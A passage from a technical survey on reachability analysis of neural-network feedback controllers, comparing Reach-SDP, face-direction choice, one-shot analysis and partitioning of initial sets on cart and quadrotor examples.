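There are no neurons, so there is no activation error, and Reach-SDP solves each step exactly. Let the initial set be the square with both coordinates between −1 and 1. The first step rotates this square by 45°, and the smallest box around the result extends from −√2 to √2 in each coordinate. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no state occupies, so the new box must be √2 times as wide again. After eight steps the plant has made a full turn and the true set is the original square, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

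Adding the four diagonal directions removes the growth. The square on its corner has faces perpendicular to these directions, and a 45° turn maps the eight directions onto each other, so every computed set equals the true set.

This works so well only because the directions match the plant's rotation angle. If the plant turns by 30° per step, a regular octagon with the same eight directions grows by 7.3 percent per step and is 2.3 times too wide after a full turn of twelve steps, compared with 42 times for a box.

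### The same effect on the cart

Near the origin, where no limit is active, the MPC law for the cart is linear. With the weights that Hu and colleagues chose, it is u = −0.4345p − 1.0285v, and the loop becomes

p(t+1) = 0.783 p(t) + 0.486 v(t)

v(t+1) = −0.435 p(t) − 0.029 v(t).

The real cart settles quickly because its state is multiplied by 0.43 per step on average, but a recursive analysis with boxes does not show this. If the current box allows positions up to 0.2 and velocities up to 0.09 in either direction, the largest position after one step is 0.783 × 0.2 + 0.486 × 0.09 = 0.20, and the largest velocity is 0.435 × 0.2 + 0.029 × 0.09 = 0.09. The analysis therefore returns the same box at every step.

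For any linear loop x(t+1) = Mx(t), boxes centred on the origin eventually grow or shrink at each step by a factor equal to the largest eigenvalue of |M|, the matrix M with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This factor is √2 for the rotation and 1 for the cart. The eight directions that Hu and colleagues used for the cart reduce its factor to at most 0.53, and adding just the pair ±(1, 1) to the box is enough to achieve this.

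The factor also determines what happens to activation error. If every step adds a new excess ε and multiplies the old excess by ρ, the total after N steps is

ε(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᴺ⁻¹).

With ρ = 0.53, the total error never exceeds 2.2ε. With ρ = 1, it is Nε after N steps, and with ρ = √2, it reaches 36ε after eight steps. Choosing directions that lower ρ can therefore make a loose treatment of the neurons tolerable.

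### Finding the dominant error

For one face with direction a at step t+1, four numbers separate the errors:

- r is the largest value of a·f(x) over the true set R(t).
- h is the largest value over the tightest set around R(t) that has the prescribed faces.
- m is the largest value over the computed set R̄(t).
- b is the offset that Reach-SDP certifies.

If R̄(t) has the same face directions, then r ≤ h ≤ m ≤ b. The difference b − m is the activation error of this step, h − r is the new shape error, and m − h is the error inherited from earlier steps.

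We can estimate r and the set needed for h by simulating states from X₀. To estimate m, we can sample R̄(t) and apply one step of the loop to each sample. Sampling tends to underestimate m, especially with many state variables, which makes the activation error look too large. For a small network, the mixed-integer program described earlier gives m exactly.

For the rotation with boxes and a = (1, 0), the numbers are:

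| Step | True maximum r | New shape error | Inherited error | Certified offset b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

At step 3 the entire excess is inherited, but it began as shape error at step 2. In a failed run, the excess at the step that crosses the limit is often inherited too, so it helps to examine the earlier steps where it first appeared. If most of it entered as activation error, tighter constraints on the neurons or splitting the initial set into smaller pieces can reduce it. If it entered as shape error, better face directions help. Analysing several steps in one program can help whenever inherited error is large.

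### Choosing the face directions

If a linear loop multiplies the state by an invertible matrix M at each step, and the rows of H are the face directions of the current set, then the rows of HM⁻¹ are the face directions of the next set. With these directions, four faces are enough to keep the computed set exact under a rotation by any angle.

The other rule chooses directions by working backwards from the property. Since a·x(t+1) = (aM)·x(t), the best bound in direction a at the next step requires a face with direction aM on the current set. For the final position of the cart near the origin, that direction is (0.783, 0.486), between (1, 0) and (1, 1). Applying the rule repeatedly gives one direction per step for each face of the goal. In a loop with a neural network, M changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, but the network's affine formula at a typical simulated state still gives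 a sensible choice.

Choosing directions by hand works for the cart because it has only two state variables and the plots are easy to inspect. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) instead applies principal component analysis (PCA) to the states from simulated trajectories at each step. PCA finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions give the orientation of a rotated box.

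The samples affect only the box's orientation. Its offsets come from an optimisation over the whole previous set, so a poor sample can make the box loose but not invalid.

PCA can miss the right orientation even in simple cases. Points spread evenly over a square vary equally in every direction, so PCA cannot distinguish the sides from the diagonals and would return essentially arbitrary directions for the rotating square. It also returns only perpendicular directions, which fit a slanted parallelogram badly.

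To find the offsets, Entesari and colleagues bound how fast a·f(x) can change and divide the set into smaller boxes until each offset is within a chosen tolerance of the best one. This nearly eliminates activation error. On the cart's plant over five steps, their method averaged 1.20 seconds with a tolerance of 0.01, compared with 2.01 seconds for Reach-SDP. Reducing the tolerance to 0.001 raised the time to 1.52 seconds and roughly doubled the number of boxes, from 4,300 to 8,800.

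Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, derive the directions from the network's weights, without any samples:

1. For a layer with weight matrix W, they turn the directions C of the incoming set into CW†. The pseudoinverse W† comes from the singular value decomposition of W and equals W⁻¹ when W is invertible.
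2. If the layer has more outputs than inputs, its output set is flat in some directions. The decomposition identifies these, and each one gets a pair of faces.
3. After each ReLU layer, they add the faces that express y ≥ 0, because a ReLU can cut off part of the set there.
4. At the end, they discard one of any two directions less than about 11° apart.

They apply this separately to the plant term Ax and the control term Bπ(x), and use both groups of directions. The first step applies the rule HM⁻¹ layer by layer. This rule does not depend on which neurons are active in the current set, so some of the faces may be of little use there.

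Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on the cart and the quadrotor, with newly trained networks, and compared it with the rotated boxes of ReachLipBnB:

| | Cart, 6 steps | Quadrotor, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive polytopes, bounds computed | 74 | 426 |
| Adaptive polytopes, time | 9.96 s | 213.67 s |
| ReachLipBnB, bounds computed | 24 | 192 |
| ReachLipBnB, time | 2.45 s | 2,170 s |

On the cart, the adaptive polytopes were much tighter than ReachLipBnB's boxes, especially at later steps. But Entesari and Fazlyab computed each polytope directly from the initial set, while ReachLipBnB computes each box from the previous one, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from the directions.

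The quadrotor test is also easier than the one by Hu and colleagues, because its initial velocities vary by only 0.0001 in either direction, a hundredth of the range in theirs.

### Polytopes or ellipsoids

Polytopes require more computation as the number of state variables n rises. A box has 2n faces. Adding the diagonals in every plane spanned by two axes brings the number to 2n², and using every nonzero direction with entries of −1, 0 or 1 brings it to 3ⁿ − 1. With two state variables, both of these larger sets have 8 faces. With the quadrotor's six, they have 72 and 728. Even 72 faces require 720 semidefinite programs over ten steps, while ellipsoids require ten.

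An ellipsoid also adapts its orientation without prescribed directions. A linear map turns every ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so there is no growth in the rotation example.

Ellipsoids fit sets with corners poorly. The smallest ellipsoid around a square has 1.57 times its area. Around a six-dimensional cube, the smallest ellipsoid is 2.4 times as wide along every axis and has 17 times the volume. A linear loop that begins with a box incurs this error only once, but in a loop with a network, the ReLUs and the clip keep producing new edges and corners that the ellipsoid has to enclose at each step.

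Entesari and Fazlyab's procedure automatically found usable directions for six state variables, with about 36 faces per step. This somewhat weakens Hu and colleagues' case for ellipsoids in higher dimensions, although Reach-SDP would still have to solve 36 semidefinite programs for 36 faces and only one for an ellipsoid.

The next program can also combine the ellipsoid and the box, since both contain R(t), by using the constraints of each with separate multipliers. For the quadrotor this takes 13 programs per step, 12 for the box and one for the ellipsoid. The box limits the coordinates that appear in the specification, and the ellipsoid removes most of the box's corners.

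### One-shot analysis

The analysis so far has been recursive, computing each set from the previous one. One-shot analysis computes R̄(t) directly from X₀ by treating t copies of the loop as one long network. The intermediate states remain variables of the semidefinite program, linked to the initial state, so the analysis doesn't have to enclose them in a polytope.

In the rotation example, this keeps the error from accumulating, even with boxes. At step 8 the combined map returns every state to its starting point, and the computed box is the original square. At odd steps the box is still √2 times as wide as the square, but this error does not affect later steps.

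Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab (2022), in *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems*, prove that the one-shot set is always contained in the recursive set if three conditions hold:

- The method finds its bounds by optimisation and has a separate group of constraints for each layer.
- The groups are separable, meaning that no constraint couples neurons in different layers and the groups share no auxiliary variables.
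- Both analyses use the same fixed face directions.

The proof compares the conditions that the two analyses place on an intermediate state. In the recursive analysis, the state has to lie in R̄(1), which means it satisfies every face inequality. For each face, some trajectory must reach at least as far in that direction as the state does, but the trajectory can differ from face to face. In the rotation example, the initial state (1, −1) reaches the right side of the box and (1, 1) reaches the top, but no initial state reaches the corner between them. The one-shot analysis requires a single trajectory that passes through the intermediate state. Every solution of the one-shot problem is therefore also allowed in the recursive problem, so the recursive maximum is at least as large.

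The theorem covers mixed-integer programs, linear-programming relaxations and backward bound propagation, which carries linear bounds from a network's output back to its input. It does not cover forward bound propagation, which works from the input to the output. On a network that imitates a two-dimensional oscillator, Chen and colleagues found that after only two steps, forward propagation gave looser bounds when run in one shot than when run recursively.

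They then tested the gain on a pole balanced on a cart, with four state variables and steps of 0.05 seconds. A ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons approximated the whole loop. They used linear programs to compute box-shaped sets. The recursive sets became too large to be useful within 8 steps, while the one-shot sets remained informative for 30. Computing the first 8 steps took 161.3 seconds in one shot and 3.1 seconds recursively. The sets enclose the network's trajectories, not those of the physical system, because the analysis does not include the network's approximation error.

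Chen and colleagues also analysed a model with a ReLU controller, a second network for the nonlinear part of the plant, and disturbances. They used backward bound propagation, which relaxes the neurons more loosely than a linear program does. Over 3 steps, the one-shot analysis took 2.22 seconds and the recursive analysis took 1.01 seconds. The one-shot sets were tighter, but both became too conservative beyond 3 steps. One-shot analysis avoids the intermediate shape error, but the activation errors from all the steps remain.

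One-shot analysis has less of an advantage when the sets have more faces. When Chen and colleagues repeated the oscillator comparison with eight faces instead of four, the gap between the two kinds of set narrowed.

### The cost of one-shot analysis in Reach-SDP

The vector ξ contains the initial state once and the neuron outputs of every step, so the LMI for t steps has n_x + tN + 1 rows, where N is the number of ReLUs including the clip. The intermediate states add no rows because each is a weighted sum of entries already in ξ.

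| Loop | Steps in one program | Rows | Pairwise multipliers | Pairs within the same step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, hidden layers of 10 and 5 | 1 | 20 | 136 | 136 |
| | 3 | 54 | 1,275 | 408 |
| | 6 | 105 | 5,151 | 816 |
| Quadrotor, two hidden layers of 32 | 1 | 77 | 2,415 | 2,415 |
| | 5 | 357 | 61,075 | 12,075 |
| | 10 | 707 | 244,650 | 24,150 |

Six steps in one program are still manageable for the cart. For the quadrotor, the multipliers are a bigger problem than the rows, because a standard interior-point solver repeatedly solves a linear system with one equation per multiplier. If that system is dense, storing it for 244,650 multipliers takes about 480 gigabytes. Keeping only the pairs within each step reduces this to roughly 5 gigabytes but loosens the bounds.

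However, the number of programs can fall, because without intermediate polytopes only the faces in the specification need an offset. Proving that the cart ends in its goal takes four programs with 105 rows instead of 48 with 20 rows. Each additional step at which the cart must stay within the track and speed limits takes four more programs.

The theorem of Chen and colleagues does not guarantee that the larger, one-shot program gives a better bound. Reach-SDP pairs neurons across layers, which violates the theorem's separability assumption. Dropping those pairs would not be enough to obtain the guarantee, because the recursive program also has constraints that the one-shot program lacks. The recursive program multiplies pairs of slacks of R̄(t), and an earlier LMI proved each slack nonnegative. That proof already uses quadratic terms, so deriving the product of two slacks from it would require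 terms of degree four, but the one-shot LMI contains only quadratic terms.

Running the recursive analysis first and adding the constraints for R̄(1), …, R̄(t−1) to the one-shot program restores the guarantee. These constraints are valid because every trajectory passes through those sets. Setting all the multipliers for earlier steps to zero leaves the last recursive program, so the best one-shot bound cannot be worse than the recursive one. With eight faces, each intermediate set adds 28 multipliers and no rows. The recursive sets also provide the input bounds needed to remove neurons that never switch.

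### Restarting every few steps

An analysis can also combine the recursive and one-shot approaches by covering several steps in one program, computing an explicit set, and restarting from it. *OVERT* (2021), which presents a verification method for nonlinear plants, calls this hybrid-symbolic analysis. Its concrete analysis corresponds to recursive analysis and computes an explicit set after every step. Its symbolic analysis corresponds to one-shot analysis and keeps the constraints of several steps together, computing an explicit set only at the end.

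The user of the *OVERT* method supplies a list of intervals. Given the list 5, 10, 5, the method computes symbolic sets at steps 5, 15 and 20, each starting from the previous symbolic set. It also computes one-step sets in between, which are quick to compute and provide the regions on which it approximates the nonlinear plant. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a similar compromise for the reverse problem of finding the states from which a loop can reach a given set.

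For the cart, a restart after step 3 keeps every program at 54 rows. Eight programs compute the set at step 3 and four more test the goal at step 6. Only the set at the restart needs well-chosen faces, so that is where additional directions are worth the extra computation. For the quadrotor, restarting every two steps gives 147 rows, and restarting every five steps gives 357.

Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, choose the restart points automatically. Given a time budget set by the user, their algorithm analyses one step from X₀, then two, then three, until it estimates that going one step deeper would use too much of the budget. It then covers the rest of the horizon in jumps of about the same depth. This puts much of the effort into the early sets, where it matters most because early errors have the most steps to grow.

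Sidrane and Tumova tested this on a pendulum, an oscillating cart called TORA, and a car with two controllers. For a similar error, it took 20 to 70 percent less time than the hand-tuned schedules of *OVERT*. A larger budget usually reduced the error. They measured the error by dividing the total volume of the computed boxes by that of the smallest boxes around a million simulated trajectories. Since both volumes are of boxes, the ratio measures how much error accumulated, but not how badly a box fits the true set.

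The algorithm would need a different time estimate for Reach-SDP. Sidrane and Tumova assume that the time to solve a program grows in proportion to the number of steps it covers. In Reach-SDP with all pairs included, the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of steps, and the time to solve a dense system grows with the cube of the number of multipliers. Doubling the number of steps could therefore take up to 64 times as long.

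Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between concrete and symbolic analysis in *Polyhedral Enclosures*. Their tool, OvertPoly, encloses each nonlinear function of the plant between piecewise linear bounds and solves mixed-integer programs. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each state variable, so its concrete sets are boxes. For a symbolic analysis, it includes one copy of the plant and network constraints per step and removes the copies that cannot affect the variable being bounded.

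Akinwande and colleagues found one-step analysis sufficient for a pendulum, an adaptive cruise controller and TORA. For a car that has to reach a goal after 50 steps, they used five symbolic analyses of ten steps each. OvertPoly proved the property in 3,941 seconds, compared with 16,348 for OVERT, but its final set had about 60 percent more volume than OVERT's.

They also varied the number of steps per program from 1 to 20 on an aircraft model with six state variables. The *OVERT* tool took more than three hours with 3 steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even with 20. But with 20 steps, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger, even though both tools kept all links between the steps. OvertPoly bounds products of the plant's variables more loosely, and that looseness compounds within a single program much as activation error does.

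## Splitting the initial set into smaller pieces

One-shot analysis keeps the history of each trajectory but does not reduce the activation error. Splitting the initial set reduces this error. The user partitions X₀ into cells, analyses each cell separately and takes the union of the results. Fewer neurons switch within a smaller cell, and a neuron that never switches needs no relaxation.

### One ReLU, cut at zero

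Let x range over [−1, 1] and let y = ReLU(x). The identity

½(1 + x) − y = ¼(1 − x²) + (xy − y²) + ¼(1 + x − 2y)²

proves that y ≤ ½(1 + x), by the same reasoning as for the one-neuron loop. This line joins the two ends of the graph, (−1, 0) and (1, 1), so no valid linear upper bound lies below it. Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, it leaves a triangle. At x = 0 the triangle contains every y from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0. The error of 0.5 in the earlier example with two identical neurons arises here: without the slope constraint, one neuron can sit at the top of the triangle and the other at the bottom.

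Cutting the interval at 0 gives a left cell where y = 0 and a right cell where y = x. Each piece of the graph is then a straight line, so an exact description is possible.

The cut alone does not provide that description. The basic Reach-SDP constraints y ≥ x, y ≥ 0 and y² = xy hold for every real x, so they are the same in both cells. Only the set constraint changes, on the right cell from 1 − x² ≥ 0 to x(1 − x) ≥ 0. The best constant bound on y − x is then 1/8, and its proof is

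1/8 − (y − x) = ½x(1 − x) + 2(xy − y²) + ⅛(1 + 2x − 4y)².

The cut has reduced the largest error from 0.5 to 0.125, but the true value of y − x on this cell is 0. The remaining error arises because the constraints do not specify the sign of the neuron's input. Adding the interval bounds described earlier for neurons that never switch fixes the sign and removes this error. Hu and colleagues mention such bounds as a possible refinement but do not include them in their printed constraints, so anyone who partitions with Reach-SDP should add them separately for each cell.

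### How many neurons stop switching

In a two-dimensional state space, a neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a straight line. If we divide a rectangular initial set into k parts per axis, that line passes through at most 2k − 1 of the k² cells. Each first-layer neuron is fixed in the remaining cells, which number at least 9 of 16 when k = 4 and at least 225 of 256 when k = 16. Deeper neurons switch along bent lines, and interval bounds may fail to show that such a neuron is fixed even when it is.

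In n dimensions, a single neuron can switch in at most kⁿ − (k − 1)ⁿ of the kⁿ cells. For six state variables and k = 4, that is up to 3,367 of the 4,096 cells. Splitting therefore becomes less effective and requires more computation as the number of state variables rises.

With polytopes and fixed face directions, a cell never gives a looser bound than the whole set, apart from solver error. The slack products of a bounded cell imply those of any polytope around it, so every proof for the larger set also works for the cell. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that partitioning tightens both linear-programming and semidefinite relaxations of ReLU networks. They solved an SDP on each part, but for standalone classifiers rather than feedback loops.

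The ellipsoid computed for a piece may extend outside the ellipsoid computed for the whole set. For example, the smallest ellipse around half of a disc has less area than the disc but extends outside it. To fix this, one can also compute the ellipsoid for the whole set and use both ellipsoids as constraints in the next step.

### The uniform partition

The simplest scheme, which Everett and colleagues describe for any method that computes reachable sets, is a grid:

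1. Choose a number of parts for each axis and cut X₀ into cells C₁, …, C_m.
2. For each cell Cᵢ, run the whole analysis from step 0 to the horizon. Call the results R̄ᵢ(t).
3. For each t, let R̄(t) be the union of R̄₁(t), …, R̄_m(t).

The union is sound because every initial state lies in some cell. If x(0) lies in Cᵢ, then x(t) lies in R̄ᵢ(t), which is part of R̄(t). This proof requires only that the cells cover X₀, so they may overlap, although overlap adds computation. A gap between two cells would break the guarantee, so neighbouring cells should use the same floating-point number for their shared edge.

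Verification does not require constructing the union, because the union avoids an obstacle if each R̄ᵢ(t) does and lies in the goal if each R̄ᵢ(N) does. Enclosing all the pieces in one polytope would bring back some of the shape error. Checking the cells separately also makes a partial result more useful. If 15 of 16 cells pass, the loop is proved safe when it starts in any of those 15, and only the last cell needs more work.

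If X₀ is not a box, we can split it by intersecting it with the cells of a grid. For the quadrotor's initial ellipsoid, we can lay a grid over the box around it and give the solver the ellipsoid's constraint together with the constraints of one cell at a time. We can skip cells that don't intersect the ellipsoid. With four parts per axis in six dimensions, 2,688 of the 4,096 cells are enough to cover it.

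Splitting the set into equal parts is a reasonable default. Anderson and colleagues show that, for cuts along one given direction, a uniform grid minimises a worst-case measure of how far their SDP's solution is from a rank-one matrix. The relaxation would be exact if the solution had rank one. For the linear-programming relaxation, they prove that finding the best division into even two parts is NP-hard. The two-part division they recommend instead is generally not parallel to the axes. The ReLU example suggests this is because the ideal cut follows the line along which a neuron switches.

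### The greedy simulation-guided partition

A uniform grid spends as much time on cells that are already tight as on the bad ones. Everett and colleagues therefore adapted a greedy scheme to closed loops, which uses simulation to decide where to cut:

1. Draw random states from X₀, simulate them, and record the smallest box around the simulated states at each step.
2. Compute the reachable sets of the whole of X₀ and put X₀ on a list.
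3. Take from the list the cell whose set extends furthest beyond the simulated states, for example at the final step.
4. If that cell's sets lie within the recorded boxes at every step, accept it, since cutting it further would not shrink the box around the union.
5. Otherwise bisect the cell, compute the reachable sets of both halves, and put both on the list.
6. Repeat from item 3 until the list is empty or the time runs out. The result is the union over all accepted cells and all cells still on the list.

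The samples affect only the choice of cuts. The accepted and listed cells together always cover X₀, so the user can stop at any point and still have a valid over-approximation.

Each bisection adds one cell but requires two new analyses. Reaching 16 cells takes 15 bisections and 31 analyses, compared with 16 for a grid. Nearly doubling the number of analyses matters little when each takes milliseconds, but it matters more when each requires solving an SDP. To avoid the extra SDPs, one can choose the cuts with fast linear bounds and run Reach-SDP only on the final cells. This is sound because the final cells cover X₀, regardless of how the cuts were chosen. Everett and colleagues say their partitioners can use Reach-SDP, but they demonstrate the greedy scheme only with linear bounds.

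The acceptance rule in item 4 suits a goal or limit that is a box. If there is an obstacle in the middle of the state space, a cell's reachable set can lie within the box around the samples and still touch the obstacle. In that case, it makes more sense to split the cells whose reachable sets touch the obstacle and accept the rest.

### What the cells cost

The run time is the number of cells multiplied by the time for one cell. Everett and colleagues measured 42.57 seconds for Reach-SDP on the cart's plant over five steps, with a network of only ten hidden neurons, and dividing the initial set into 16 cells multiplied that time by almost 16 while cutting the error from 207 to 12. At 42.57 seconds per cell, the totals on one processor are:

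| Parts per axis | Two state variables | Six state variables |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 cells, 3 minutes | 64 cells, 45 minutes |
| 4 | 16 cells, 11 minutes | 4,096 cells, 48 hours |
| 8 | 64 cells, 45 minutes | 262,144 cells, 129 days |

The last column is optimistic, because a plant with six state variables also has more faces per set and usually a larger network. However, removing the neurons that never switch shrinks the program for each cell.

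The cells do not depend on each other, so they can be processed in parallel. On 64 processors, the computation takes 45 minutes instead of 48 hours, if there is enough memory to run 64 solvers at once. Distributing cells is better than distributing faces, because all the faces of a set must be computed before the next step can begin, while each cell can be processed up to the horizon without waiting for the others.

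Splitting fewer axes leaves fewer cells to run. In the first layer, axis k contributes |W_jk| w_k to the width of neuron j's input, where W_jk is the weight and w_k is the width of the cell along that axis. The quadrotor's initial set is five times as wide in each position as in each velocity, so splitting the positions should reduce the input widths most unless the weights on the velocities are much larger. Splitting only the three position axes into four parts each makes 64 cells, compared with 4,096 for all six axes. This estimate covers only the first layer at the first step, so it is worth testing each axis directly by bisecting it, running both halves and measuring how far the offset that failed has moved. Testing all six axes takes twelve runs.

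Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, split the initial set unevenly. Their ground robot moves at constant speed in the plane, and a network with hidden layers of 40, 20 and 10 neurons sets its turning rate. They found by trial and error that they needed 6 parts for each position coordinate but 18 for the heading, presumably because the heading enters the plant through a sine and a cosine. Using 18 parts on every axis would have made nine times as many cells.

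Some errors take less computation to remove by other means than by splitting. In the rotating-square example, boxes around the whole square were 16 times too wide after eight steps. With four parts per axis, the union of the boxes is 4.75 times too wide, because each cell's box still grows by a factor of 16 but starts at a quarter of the width. Even with 256 cells, the union is almost twice too wide. Adding the four diagonal face directions made the computed set exact without splitting.

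### Cutting later sets

A partition of X₀ may be too fine for the first steps and too coarse for later ones, so one can also split a computed set R̄(t) and continue from each piece. The soundness proof is the same, with R̄(t) in place of X₀.

If we cut late, R̄(t) already contains unreachable states, and the analysis takes time to process cells full of them. Cutting late also cannot undo earlier growth. If we leave the rotating square whole for four steps and then cut its box into 16 cells, the union at step 8 is 7 times too wide, compared with 4.75 times if we cut the initial set into 16 cells. The number of cells can also grow quickly, since cutting every piece in four at each of six steps would produce 4⁶ = 4,096 pieces. Enclosing the pieces in one polytope before each new cut keeps the number down but loses the record of where each piece came from.

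Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, decide when and where to cut by watching how fast each box grows. Their sets are boxes, and the user gives a maximum width for each axis. At every control step the algorithm does the following for each box:

1. It follows the box for a fraction γ of the step and measures the factor C by which its width changes.
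2. It estimates the factor for the full step as C^(1/γ). In discrete time γ is 1, and the estimate is the actual value.
3. If the estimated width exceeds the limit, it returns to the start of the step and cuts the box in half along every axis.
4. It treats each new box the same way, up to a maximum depth.

A second depth limit controls how often the algorithm recomputes bounds on the network. Below that depth, a cell reuses the bounds of the larger cell that contains it. This is sound because a bound that holds on the larger cell also holds on the smaller one. Splitting still reduces the error bound, which has separate terms for the width of the initial box and the looseness of the network bounds, because smaller boxes reduce the first term without any new analysis of the network. Reach-SDP could reuse its bounds on neuron inputs in the same way.

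Harapanahalli and colleagues compared several partitioning methods on the cart, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 neurons, the initial rectangle from the Reach-SDP preprint and five steps. They ran each method with a coarse and a fine setting:

| Method | Coarse: time, final area | Fine: time, final area |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction-guided | 0.079 s, 0.10 | 0.833 s, 0.0075 |
| Uniform, same kind of bounds | 0.259 s, 0.15 | 1.466 s, 0.0090 |
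| Uniform, Reach-LP | 0.212 s, 0.15 | 3.149 s, 0.010 |
| Greedy simulation-guided, Reach-LP | 0.913 s, 0.53 | 2.164 s, 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB | 0.956 s, 0.54 | 3.681 s, 0.012 |

The first two rows are the fairest test of adaptive cutting, because they differ mainly in how the cells are chosen. At the fine setting, the plain grid took 43 percent less time than the greedy adaptive scheme and gave a 17 percent smaller area. The greedy scheme probably did worse because it tries to shrink the box around the final set, while the table reports the area of the union, and large cells in the middle add to that area.

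The gain was smaller on a nonlinear vehicle with four state variables and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. With network bounds recomputed down to the second level, adaptive cutting took 3.33 seconds instead of 4.27, and the final volume fell by only 2 percent. The user can exclude an axis from the width test by giving it an infinite limit, as Harapanahalli and colleagues did for the vehicle's heading and speed. But every cut still halves all the axes, which makes 16 new boxes for the vehicle and would make 64 for the quadrotor. If each box requires solving an SDP, bisecting only the axis that exceeds its limit by the most would be better.

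None of these methods solves an SDP for each cell. The contraction-guided algorithm uses fast linear and interval bounds, and ReachLipBnB, a branch-and-bound method by Entesari and colleagues, uses an SDP only to bound how fast the network's output can change.

*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, an algorithm that chooses among three kinds of cut. It can split the initial set, split the set at a later step, or split on a neuron, so that the neuron is on in one branch and off in the other. It uses the gradient of the bound to estimate how much each possible cut would help, then makes the most promising one. A split on a neuron is the cut at zero from the ReLU example. With these splits, the number of pieces does not multiply with the number of state variables, though it can still multiply with the number of neurons that switch.

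To measure the value of later cuts, Akinwande and colleagues gave the algorithm a budget of 96 branches and compared it with a version that could split only the initial set:

| Benchmark | Initial set only | Later sets too |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 4 state variables | 86 s, volume 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 s, volume 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control, 6 state variables | 2,272 s, volume 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s, volume 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

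Later cuts made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller and took 25 and 15 percent more time, respectively. The result is the opposite for the rotating square, where all the error is shape error and grows from the first step. In a loop with a nonlinear plant and a network, much of the error can arise later, when a set crosses a strongly curved region or many switching lines.

After a later cut, each branch needs its own bounds for all the following steps. A bound computed from one piece of R̄(t) covers only the trajectories through that piece, so it would be unsound for a neighbouring piece. CLIPPER computes all its bounds by linear propagation on GPUs, and Akinwande and colleagues did not test it with an SDP.

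### Refining only where the test fails

A loose set is acceptable if it doesn't intersect the avoid set. Rober and How base constraint-aware refinement on this observation. The method tightens sets without splitting any of them into cells. It computes each set from the previous one and checks it against the constraints. When a set violates them, the method recomputes that set by one-shot analysis from an earlier set. If this is not enough, it works back to X₀ in jumps of a chosen maximum length and recomputes the sets at the ends of the jumps.

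The ground robot has to pass two round obstacles within 52 steps, and the first conflict appeared at about step 35. The method then recomputed a few sets in jumps of ten steps and proved the robot safe in 9.32 seconds. Splitting the initial set into 6 × 6 × 18 = 648 cells also proved it safe, but took 33,696 set computations, 540 seconds and all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. Reach-SDP took 8.5 seconds per step on the small cart network, and at that rate 33,696 computations would take more than three days.

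Recomputing sets every ten steps took 9.71 seconds and failed, because two sets near the end still touched an obstacle. Rober and How then enlarged the obstacles to see which method would fail first. The partition worked with radii up to 0.11 larger. Constraint-aware refinement worked up to an increase of 0.20 when its jumps were at most 10 steps long, and up to 0.29 when they could be 24. No method with box-shaped sets could have worked beyond an increase of 0.33.

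These tests also used fast linear bounds. Long jumps would be harder with Reach-SDP, since ten steps of the quadrotor in one program already need 707 rows. The rule for choosing where to refine is easier to carry over, because it can also be used to choose which cells to split and which bounds to use. Only cells that fail with linear bounds need an SDP. If 3 of the cart's 16 cells fail, running Reach-SDP on those three takes about two minutes, compared with eleven for all sixteen, and the union is just as sound.

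## How Reach-SDP compares with the linear-programming tool Reach-LP

Most of the partitioning results above come from linear bounds, which take milliseconds per cell, while semidefinite programs take seconds. Reach-LP applies such bounds to the same kind of loop as Reach-SDP. Everett and colleagues kept the fixed face directions and the recursion over time steps, but replaced the semidefinite program for each face with a linear program. The two programs relax the network differently, and either can give the tighter bound, although Everett and colleagues describe theirs as a reformulation of the SDP.

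### Linear bounds on the network

Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u for every state in the current set. If l is negative and u positive, the neuron can switch, and two lines enclose its graph:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and its slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. If the neuron never switches, both lines match the graph exactly.

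CROWN, a method that Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, combines these lines into bounds on the whole network. It works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. For an upper bound on that sum, CROWN replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs of the last hidden layer. Those inputs are weighted sums of the outputs one layer earlier, so the same substitution works again, and so on back to the state. For a lower bound, the two lines trade places. The result is a pair of linear functions with

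Φx + φ ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + ψ for every x in the current set.

CROWN finds l and u for each hidden layer by running the same procedure on the part of the network before that layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³. Reach-LP repeats this computation at every time step.

### From the linear bounds to a face

For a face with direction a, write B_j for the column of B that belongs to control input j. Then

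a·x(t+1) = aAx + Σⱼ (a·B_j) πⱼ(x) + a·c.

To bound this from above, Reach-LP uses the upper bound on πⱼ where a·B_j is positive or zero, and the lower bound where it is negative. Each control input then becomes a linear function of the state, and the whole right side takes the form m·x + n, with a known vector m and a known number n. The offset of the face is

b = the largest value of m·x + n over R̄(t).

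If R̄(t) is a polytope, this is a linear program with one unknown per state variable and one inequality per face of R̄(t). For the cart, with eight face directions, the program has two unknowns and eight inequalities. The neurons do not appear in it because CROWN has already eliminated them.

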